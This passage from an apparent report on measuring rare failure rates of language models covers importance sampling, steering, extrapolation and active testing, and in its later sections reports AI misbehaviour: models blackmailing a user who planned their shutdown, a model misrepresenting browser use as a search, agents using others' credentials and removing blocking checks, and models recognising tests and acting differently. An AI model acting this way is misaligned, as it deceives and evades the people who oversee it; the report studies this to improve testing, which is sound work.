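Suppose the probability of failure on each question, p, is one in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 questions has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures. But if people ask a billion such questions, about 1,000 of the answers will be failures.

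Even if all N sampled responses are safe, p could therefore still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for random search. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. Its true rate of misgrading could still have been as high as about one in 900.

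Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated testing can reveal. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to five fairly small language models, once with the randomness switched off and 10,000 times with it on. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one test without randomness | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
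|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Choosing which prompts to test again

Collecting 10,000 responses to every prompt is impractical, so the tester has to choose which prompts to test again. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tried to predict which prompts with no observed failures would produce one later. They collected 5 responses to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, then a separate set of 150 responses to each.

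For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses hardly changed between the small run (7.50 per cent) and the large one (7.54 per cent), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. This can happen because a prompt that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of passing five tests and a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 150, yet its expected contribution to the average is the same in both runs. The small run is therefore enough to estimate the average, but it misses about half of the failing prompts.

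Of the 4,923 prompts with five safe responses, 790 failed in the large run. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the small run's results to predict these hidden failures from each prompt's embedding and simple features of its text. They ranked the 4,923 prompts by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4 per cent, whereas a random tenth would contain about 79. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7 per cent of the hidden failures.

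A much simpler rule did almost as well. It ranks the clean prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. Checking the top tenth of this ranking would have found only about 24 per cent of Qwen's hidden failures, even with 771 known failures to compare with, and 17 per cent of Gemma's. Neighbour search uses the same idea, and both methods are weak at finding kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

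Five safe responses are evidence that a prompt's failure probability is low, so a tester with many untested prompts will usually find more failing prompts by testing new ones than by repeating the same one. Repeated testing makes more sense when there are few prompts or when each one matters, as with a hospital's list of its most common dosage questions.

### Importance sampling

With 150 responses per prompt, a tester can detect failures that have a probability of about 1 per cent. Measuring a probability of one in a million requires another method, such as importance sampling. The tester draws responses from a model that fails much more often, called the proposal, and then corrects for the difference between the proposal and the model being tested.

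Let P(r) be the probability that the target system writes response r, and Q(r) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(r) be 1 if r is a failure and 0 if it is not. From k responses r₁, …, r_k written by the proposal, the tester calculates

estimate of p = (1/k) Σ h(rᵢ) P(rᵢ)/Q(rᵢ)

The weight of a response r is P(r)/Q(r), which is small when the proposal produces r much more often than the target system does. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target system can.

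Suppose a chatbot gives a certain fatal answer with probability one in a million, and the proposal gives it with probability 0.1. Among 1,000 responses from the proposal, about 100 are fatal, and each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, which is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10 per cent of the true value. A tester sampling from the chatbot itself would need about 100 million responses to measure p that precisely.

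### Why long responses can ruin the estimate

In that example, every fatal answer had the same weight. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the weight is a product with one factor for each token, so a 500-token response has 500 dimensions in this sense. Small differences between the models multiply across tokens and can make the weights vary enormously.

Suppose the proposal also differs slightly from the chatbot in wording. At each of T places in the response, the chatbot chooses between two equally good words with probability 0.5 each, while the proposal chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The choice has nothing to do with safety, but the difference in probabilities multiplies the average squared weight by 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4, or about 1.042, at every place.

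| Places where the wording can differ | Responses needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 59,000 |
| 500 | 730 billion |

Beyond about 280 places, importance sampling needs more than the 100 million responses that direct sampling would take. With 500 places, a typical weight is only about 1/24,000 of the average, so most batches give an estimate that is far too low, and the tester may not notice the problem. Occasionally, a single response with a huge weight makes the estimate far too high.

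The proposal therefore has to fail often but otherwise write as much like the target system as possible. Angell and colleagues build one by activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations. They obtain the numbers by comparing the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. Two further steps limit the weights. At each token, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the target system's. After the first few tokens, the target system can write the rest of the response, which makes every later factor in the weight exactly 1. In the example above, switching after ten tokens would keep the number of responses at 1,400 or less, however long the answer is.

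Steering only the first few words of an answer works if they largely determine whether the answer is harmful. A chatbot that begins to comply with a harmful request, for example, will often continue. But a wrong dose may appear 300 tokens into an otherwise normal answer, and steering the opening would do little to make that error more common.

### Results with deliberately unsafe models

Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the 313 requests to choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point. They then compared estimates from 1,000 proposal responses with direct counts from 10,000 target responses, and most agreed closely. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

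The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A direct count from 10,000 responses gives little information about probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with a count of zero. The paper also reports an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That may be correct, but the estimate would also be very low if the proposal never generated the target system's usual failures.

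They also used the method to test how much the wording of a request matters. A language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target system. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst rewrite. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. An accurate failure probability for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to the probability for the same request worded differently.

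The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason at length before answering. Long reasoning would add many more factors to each importance weight.

### Mistakes by the judge

The sixth condition also requires a judge who makes no mistakes. Even very rare mistakes add up when a judge looks at thousands of responses to one prompt. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 responses. The high percentages in the right-hand column of the first table could therefore include some false alarms.

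Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a person on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 80 per cent. From their figures, the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the person considered safe. Its false alarm rate must have been far lower on the full set, since it flagged only 0.63 per cent of Gemma's responses. But even a rate of one in 1,000 would make 14 per cent of safe prompts appear to fail at least once in 150 responses, close to the 16 per cent of Qwen's clean prompts that did. Some of the ranking's success could therefore come from predicting which prompts cause false alarms.

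Importance sampling makes false alarms distort the estimate more. In the example of the fatal answer, a harmless response has a weight of about 1.1, because the chatbot writes such responses slightly more often than the proposal does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a batch of 1,000, that error adds 0.0011 to the estimate, about 1,100 times the true probability. A person should read the flagged responses with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result. This check does not find failures that the judge missed.

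### Following a graded score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare responses without building an unsafe model. They use a method from physics that starts with an ordinary response, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. The program accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours high values of a chosen score. After many steps, it is sampling from a tilted distribution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

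P(r) × e^(λs(r))

where s(r) is the score and λ sets how strongly the search favours it. The researchers run the search at several values of λ and combine the results to work out how often the untilted model would produce each score.

They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They scored its output with a readability index to estimate how often it writes text that is much too hard for children. With the same number of tokens, about 400 million, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Its estimates for the rarest outputs are rough, since doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%.

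Many of the extreme examples were not difficult prose. In one, the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the index rated as very hard to read because its score rises with the number of letters per word. Bayesian red teaming can exploit its classifier's mistakes in the same way.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, but a misplaced decimal point can appear without any gradual rise. Dorman and colleagues say that in such cases someone would have to construct a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest.

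### Extrapolating from an exaggerated model

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method that Reichherzer and colleagues propose, uses the effect of safety training itself. It needs the model from before the training and the model from after it. If training made a failure rare, reversing the change should make the failure common again. The method constructs a family of models by setting the probability of each next token to

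log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the original. Values above 0 move the model further from the trained version than the original is.

In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens. A plain comparison is a failure, because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. The method then has three steps:

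1. Amplify: increase α until the failure becomes common.
2. Locate: sample unlabelled responses at many values of α, measure how far each version has moved from the original model, and use this to find a range in which the failure rate seems to grow steadily.
3. Estimate: label one batch at a point α* in that range, and extrapolate back to the trained model.

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line:

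failure rate at α = (failure rate at α*) × e^(s(α − α*))

The slope s comes from the same batch. For each failing response, the token probabilities are used to calculate how quickly the response's probability would change with α, and s is the average of these rates. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or 12 per cent. If the slope were 1.5, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. This estimate is sensitive to the slope. If the slope were 1.7 instead, the estimate would be a third as large.

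Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, which sometimes took hundreds of thousands of responses. At rates down to about one in 100,000, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. A program could check every failure exactly, so the judge's mistakes did not affect the comparison.

The labelled batch can also be used for importance sampling, with the exaggerated model as the proposal. This worked well on short expressions, where each failure takes only one form, but sometimes failed badly on longer functions, as five of the twelve cases show. A value of 1 in the last two columns means the estimate matches the direct count.

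| Direct count of the failure rate | Share of real failures whose code also appeared in the labelled batch | Extrapolation, relative to direct count | Importance sampling, relative to direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

In the first row, the exaggerated model failed in different ways from the trained one, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low. In the second, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation did better in both cases, but it did worse when the batch contained most of the real failures. A tester can't know in advance which situation applies, but a large gap between the two estimates is a warning that at least one of them is far off.

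ALE mainly reduces the number of labels needed. For the short expressions, it needed 14,300 labelled responses, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal, but it generated nearly as many responses overall. ALE works only for failures that the safety training affected. If training left a dangerous behaviour unchanged, reversing the training won't make it common enough to measure.

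### When the prompts vary

A developer could remove the randomness by always using the most probable token. One test would then show how the model responds to a given prompt, but users would still send prompts that nobody had tested. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this version of the problem. They draw prompts at random from a precisely defined distribution, such as strings of Python tokens ending in a colon, and estimate how often the model will output a particular token next.

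The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run each on about 4.3 billion prompts to estimate the true token probabilities closely. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, changing the prompts to make the target token more likely. The one that worked better on larger models changed one token at a time, using the network's gradients to find promising replacements. The other two methods extrapolated from the network's internal activations. The more successful one split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. With this method, 65,536 real activations produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some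 of which give the rare output.

Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. The simpler extrapolation was hardly better than guessing the same value every time. But before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Recombination's estimates were usually too high, because parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent.

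Their own method is a form of splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The program starts with many artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but more scattered. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored better on two of the three models and matched recombination on the third. Recombination scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A tester deciding whether to release a medical chatbot might well prefer recombination because it errs on the high side.

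All of these tests used single-token outputs and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently. Dangerous answers are usually long, and people don't choose their words independently.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A tester can also measure failure probabilities on a modest number of prompts and forecast the worst one among many more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a regular pattern in the prompts with the highest failure probabilities. If p(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then roughly

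−log p(n) = A × n^(−b)

where A and b are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts in the sample. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 is about 1 in 500, and for the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

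Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent of the time for a simpler statistical model.

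In most of these experiments, a failure meant the model producing one particular sentence, because computing that sentence's probability takes only one run of the model. The forecasts were also good in a smaller experiment that used sampled answers. Importance sampling could make that approach practical. Angell and colleagues used their estimates from 30 per cent of their rewritten requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent.

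The forecasts can also help to choose tests. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a stronger language model or a cheaper one should write the prompts for a search with a fixed budget. The forecasts led to the right choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always using the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the right one 79 per cent of the time.

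Every forecast assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but an attacker has reason to choose different ones. It also assumes that the worst prompts follow the same trend as the bad ones. Suppose one question in a million makes a chatbot recommend an overdose every time, because of a fault that affects no other question. The ten worst prompts in a sample of 1,000 would give no hint of that fault.

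### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Most of these methods need at least one example of the failure, though an altered model can produce it. Wu and Hilton describe a case in which finding an example is practically impossible. SHA-256 is a hash function, a program that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular string, but we can easily estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, because the output behaves like 256 coin tosses.

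The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to do something similar for neural networks, using a network's structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a different internal feature causes each of these extremes, and each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, the estimated probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and calculating it doesn't require finding an input that activates all 20 features.

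The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the features are independent. If all 20 always became active together, the true probability would be 1 per cent. The research problem is to find out which parts of a network are related and assume independence only for the rest.

One version of the idea works through the network layer by layer. It starts with a simple description of the inputs, such as the average of each number and how the numbers vary together, then calculates an approximate description of the activations in each layer through to the output. The approximations can hide important connections. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two results agree. The results always agree, but a method that doesn't track where the first one came from treats them as independent coin tosses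 and estimates that they agree half the time. For such reasons, the Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to explain the problem.

The main attraction of analysing the network is that it could protect against a system that recognises tests, which might behave well on every prompt a tester could write and cause harm only in real use. A search for failing prompts would find nothing in such a system, but an analysis of the network might still detect the conditions under which it would act differently. Exact probabilities are infeasible to compute in general, so the Center hopes for estimates good enough to distinguish a system that would deliberately cause harm from one that would not.

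Progress so far is limited. In 2024, the Center reported that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. Recombination, which came from the same line of research, performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments. According to Parulekar and Liu, later work by Wu and colleagues (2026) outperformed sampling, including for some rare events, without running the network on any sampled inputs. But those networks were untrained, with random parameters, and their inputs followed a simple normal distribution. Training creates connections between a network's parts that make it risky to assume the parts are independent.

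## From failures found in tests to the failure rate in use

The seventh condition is that test results carry over to use. In the darkness example, the classifier failed on the same pictures whether a tester or a customer took them. Once the tester had found w, the failure rate in use was the share of customers' pictures darker than w.

A large system's failure rate in use is hard to estimate from a list of failures found in tests. The search picked candidates that were likely to fail, people may use the system in ways the pool of test candidates doesn't reflect, and the system may behave differently in a test. A tester can correct for the first problem by weighting the results, but no weighting corrects for the other two.

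### How a search exaggerates the failure rate

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 questions to a medical chatbot, and 10 of them lead to dangerous answers. A search labels 50 questions and finds 8 of the 10. The failure rate among the tested questions is 16 per cent, but the prevalence in the whole pool is 1 per cent.

The tester can correct this by weighting each result, as in importance sampling. Suppose the surrogate marks 50 of 1,000 questions as suspicious, including all 10 failures. The program tests each suspicious question with probability 0.8 and each of the other 950 with probability 1/95, which comes to about 50 tests. Each result is weighted by 1 divided by the question's chance of selection, so a failure from the suspicious group counts as 1.25 failures. If the tests find 8 failures, they count as 10, and the estimated failure rate is 1 per cent.

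Weighting the test results to estimate the failure rate in use works only if the program selects candidates partly at random. If it always tests the highest-scoring candidate, each candidate's chance of selection is either 1 or 0, and no weights can make the tested candidates represent the rest.

The same problem arises when people design a test to provoke a failure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave language models the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the chatbot down and was having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail, but the researchers had set out to produce that result and had closed off the alternatives one by one, for instance by making the chief executive unreachable on a plane. The experiment showed what the models could do, but nobody can calculate a failure rate in use from it.

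Very small selection chances cause a different problem, which is that the estimate can vary widely between runs. Suppose that one of the ten failures is among the 950 questions that the surrogate predicts to be safe. In 94 runs out of 95, the program doesn't test that question, and the estimate averages 0.9 per cent. In the remaining run, this one failure counts as 95 failures and the estimate jumps to about 10.4 per cent. The average over many runs is exactly 1 per cent, so the method is unbiased, but a tester usually has only one run. If the question had no chance of selection, even the average would be wrong.

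### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of correction into a method for choosing tests, with the aim of estimating a model's average loss from as few labels as possible. The program draws candidates at random, but is more likely to draw those with a large predicted loss. If each candidate's chance of being drawn is exactly proportional to its loss, candidates with large losses get small weights and every test contributes about the same amount to the estimate, so the result hardly depends on which candidates are drawn.

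The loss on a candidate can't be calculated until the candidate has a label, so a surrogate model has to predict it. Suppose the target system classifies a dose as safe or unsafe, and gives "safe" a probability of 99 per cent. If the surrogate also gives "safe" 99 per cent, the expected loss is 0.08 bits. If the surrogate gives "safe" only 60 per cent, the expected loss is 2.67 bits, and the program is 33 times as likely to pick that candidate. In effect, the program favours cases on which the two models disagree.

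The standard estimator, from earlier work by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, also allows for the fact that the pool shrinks as testing goes on. For M labels from a pool of N candidates, it is

estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m × loss_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the chance with which the program picked the m-th candidate from those still untested. If all the remaining candidates were equally likely, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. A candidate picked with twice that chance gets a weight of about a half, provided the budget is small compared with the pool.

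Testers keep the weights under control by setting a minimum chance of selection. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, prove a limit on the variance that shows what this minimum is worth. Suppose each untested candidate has a chance of at least β/N at every draw. For yes-or-no failures with prevalence p, and a pool much larger than M, their result implies

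variance of the estimate ≤ p/(βM)

Random choice corresponds to β = 1. If the minimum chance of selection is a tenth of the chance under random choice, the upper limit on the variance is ten times as high. The actual variance may be far lower if the surrogate is good, but a tester who doesn't trust the surrogate can rely only on the limit.

### Active testing of language models

The original method was impractical for large models because the tester had to retrain the surrogate repeatedly and run both the surrogate and the target system on the whole pool. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced these costs in three ways:

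1. They built the surrogate by in-context learning, which means putting labelled examples (usually 50) into the prompt of an existing language model. They never updated it, so each candidate needed only one surrogate run.
2. They used a surrogate smaller than the target system. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose the tests for one with 70 billion.
3. In one version, they chose tests by the surrogate's own uncertainty instead of its disagreement with the target system. The target system then had to run only on the chosen candidates.

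The experiments covered film reviews, financial news, subjective and objective sentences, hate speech and multiple-choice exam questions. On the first four, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the method reduced error by a median of 32 per cent compared with random testing. Reductions typically ranged from 25 to 50 per cent and reached 80 per cent in the best cases. These figures are for squared error, which in random testing is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random testing would need about 47 per cent more labels to match the median reduction.

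The table shows a pattern that matters for safety testing but is not visible in these averages. It uses the paper's results for the 70-billion-parameter target after 400 labels, with the 7-billion-parameter surrogate. The target did each task twice, once with only an instruction and once with labelled examples in its prompt. The examples made it more accurate.

| Task | Accuracy, instruction only | Change in error compared with random testing | Accuracy, with examples | Change in error compared with random testing |
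|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 26% | −57% | 94% | −35% |
| Film reviews | 77% | −61% | 94% | −6% |
| Subjective or objective | 55% | −51% | 96% | +3% |
| Hate speech | 84% | −50% | 90% | +4% |
| Exam questions | 61% | +28% | 65% | +30% |

Most of the benefit disappeared for the more accurate version of the target, probably because a small surrogate can't predict the mistakes of a much better model. On the first four tasks, the correlation between the surrogate's scores and the accurate target's losses was between −0.03 and 0.39. A system nearly ready for release is more like the accurate target than the inaccurate one.

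A larger surrogate didn't always help. With a 70-billion-parameter surrogate, the error on film reviews after 400 labels was more than three times that of random testing. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. They inspected the 45 reviews on which the target had the largest losses and found that 75 per cent were mislabelled. A search for large losses will also find mislabelled examples, for the same reason that a search for high severity finds a judge's mistakes.

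The tester also needs to know how far to trust an estimate from a single run. Berrada and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws new random samples from the weighted results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. Their approximate 95 per cent intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88 per cent of the time. After the first 100 labels, this coverage reached about 94 per cent in most runs.

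### Whether the savings extend to rare failures

None of these experiments tested rare failures. Hate speech, the rarest class in the language model tasks, made up 11 per cent of its dataset, and the savings refer to average loss.

An example suggests when targeted sampling would help with rare failures. Suppose a pool of a million questions contains 100 dangerous ones, and the tester can label only 1,000. Random testing has a 90 per cent chance of finding none. Suppose instead that a surrogate flags 10,000 questions, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the program takes 90 per cent of its draws from them. It will find about 8 failures. Each flagged question was 90 times as likely to be drawn as under random testing, so each failure found among them gets a weight of 1/90. The estimated failure rate is about 0.009 per cent, close to the true 0.01 per cent, with a standard error of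 roughly a third of the estimate.

The improvement over random testing is very large, but it depends on the surrogate flagging dangerous questions. If it had flagged none of them, the program would have had a 1 per cent chance of finding any, compared with 10 per cent for random testing. The bootstrap would not reveal this problem, because if all 1,000 verdicts are "safe", every new set drawn from them is also entirely safe, and the estimated error is zero.

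Newer estimators use a second model's predictions to reduce the variance. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues calculate the loss each candidate would have if this model's answers were correct. From each measured loss, they subtract a multiple of the difference between that candidate's implied loss and the pool's average implied loss. These differences sum to zero over the whole pool, so the estimate stays unbiased if the multiple is fixed. If the correction has a correlation of 0.9 with the original estimate, the best multiple removes 81 per cent of the variance. The method's confidence intervals are valid for large samples, but a sample with only one or two failures is effectively small, even if it contains many tests.

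A tester can also let the surrogate predict every result and average the predictions, as ProEval does. Berrada and colleagues tested this kind of estimator with a simple surrogate and found that it usually did much worse than weighting, because the surrogate's errors went directly into the estimate.

### When people use the system differently

The failure rate in use depends on how often people ask each question, so it can differ from even a correct estimate of the prevalence in a pool. If the tester knows these frequencies, the weights can include them, but future frequencies are harder to know. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in a million ordinary questions and on one in 1,000 questions about infants' doses. If these questions make up 0.1 per cent of the total, the failure rate in use is 2 in a million. If parents hear that the chatbot is good at such questions and the share rises to 1 per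 cent, the failure rate becomes 11 in a million, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases.

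For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. A standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before, did so in 7. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better on average than assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model. It did better mainly where the rates did change.

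The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. If the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes over these few months in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect.

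That result applies to successive versions of one chatbot. The researchers warn against extending it to a model with substantially new abilities or tools, since people would use such a model for things that don't appear in old conversations. Even within a single release, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions during that time.

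Real conversations are also a poor place to look for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. This is the weighting method again, and it depends on someone being able to identify the risky conversations.

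### When the target system recognises a test

Weighting also assumes that a candidate that passes in the test would pass in use. Testers have reason to doubt this for language models, which can often tell a test from a real request. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations from several sources and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also measured how often the model, while producing its answers, had reasoned about how they would be graded or overseen. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming.

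| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Metagaming in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The two columns measure different things. When asked, the model can identify almost any traditional test, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question. It reasons about grading far less often without being asked, especially in plain mathematics. But it did reason about grading unprompted most of the time in tests of its conduct, where a change in behaviour would matter most.

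Newer models show more of this awareness. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Measures of awareness often depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. Testers may therefore find awareness harder to measure in future.

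Some evidence suggests that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after the passages about being tested were removed from a model's reasoning.

A newer study found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

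The explanation seems to be what the models inferred about the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases matched real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the result suggests that adding a fixed allowance for good behaviour under observation is unlikely to work, because even the direction of the error depends on which purpose a model infers.

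Tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on this test also tended to do better in real use.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 identified the simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. Programming agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run commands and contact other services, and developers don't want an unreleased model to do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of those systems. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per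 cent expected from guessing. But OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Eliciting bad contexts

Testers would have less need to predict future use if they could directly find the contexts in which a system behaves badly. Irving and colleagues (2025) call this open problem "eliciting bad contexts". Suppose a system behaves well in context A but contains enough information to identify a related context B in which it would behave badly. The task is to use that information to produce B.

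For example, a medical chatbot might answer every dosage question in the pool correctly but give fatal advice when a hospital's software supplies the patient's weight in pounds. A tester searching from outside would have to think of that situation or find it by luck. A solution to the problem would take the chatbot and an ordinary dosage question and return the conversation with the weight in pounds. That conversation would be both the first failure that neighbour search needs and a candidate that was missing from the pool.

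Current methods do only part of this. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to change a task and its surroundings, watch how a model responds and try again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. But the agents search by trial and error, so they can miss failures in contexts far from any they tried. A tester with access to a model's internals can sometimes force a failure by changing the model's activations, but the altered model may do things that no real input would make it do.

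Testers might have a complete description of a context that causes a failure and still be unable to create an input to test it. For example, if a system misbehaves only when it sees a document with a valid digital signature from a certain bank, the bank can produce that document, but testers without its key can't. The hardest case would be a system that deliberately hid its behaviour, because it would behave well in any context that looked like a test.

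### What an unsuccessful search shows

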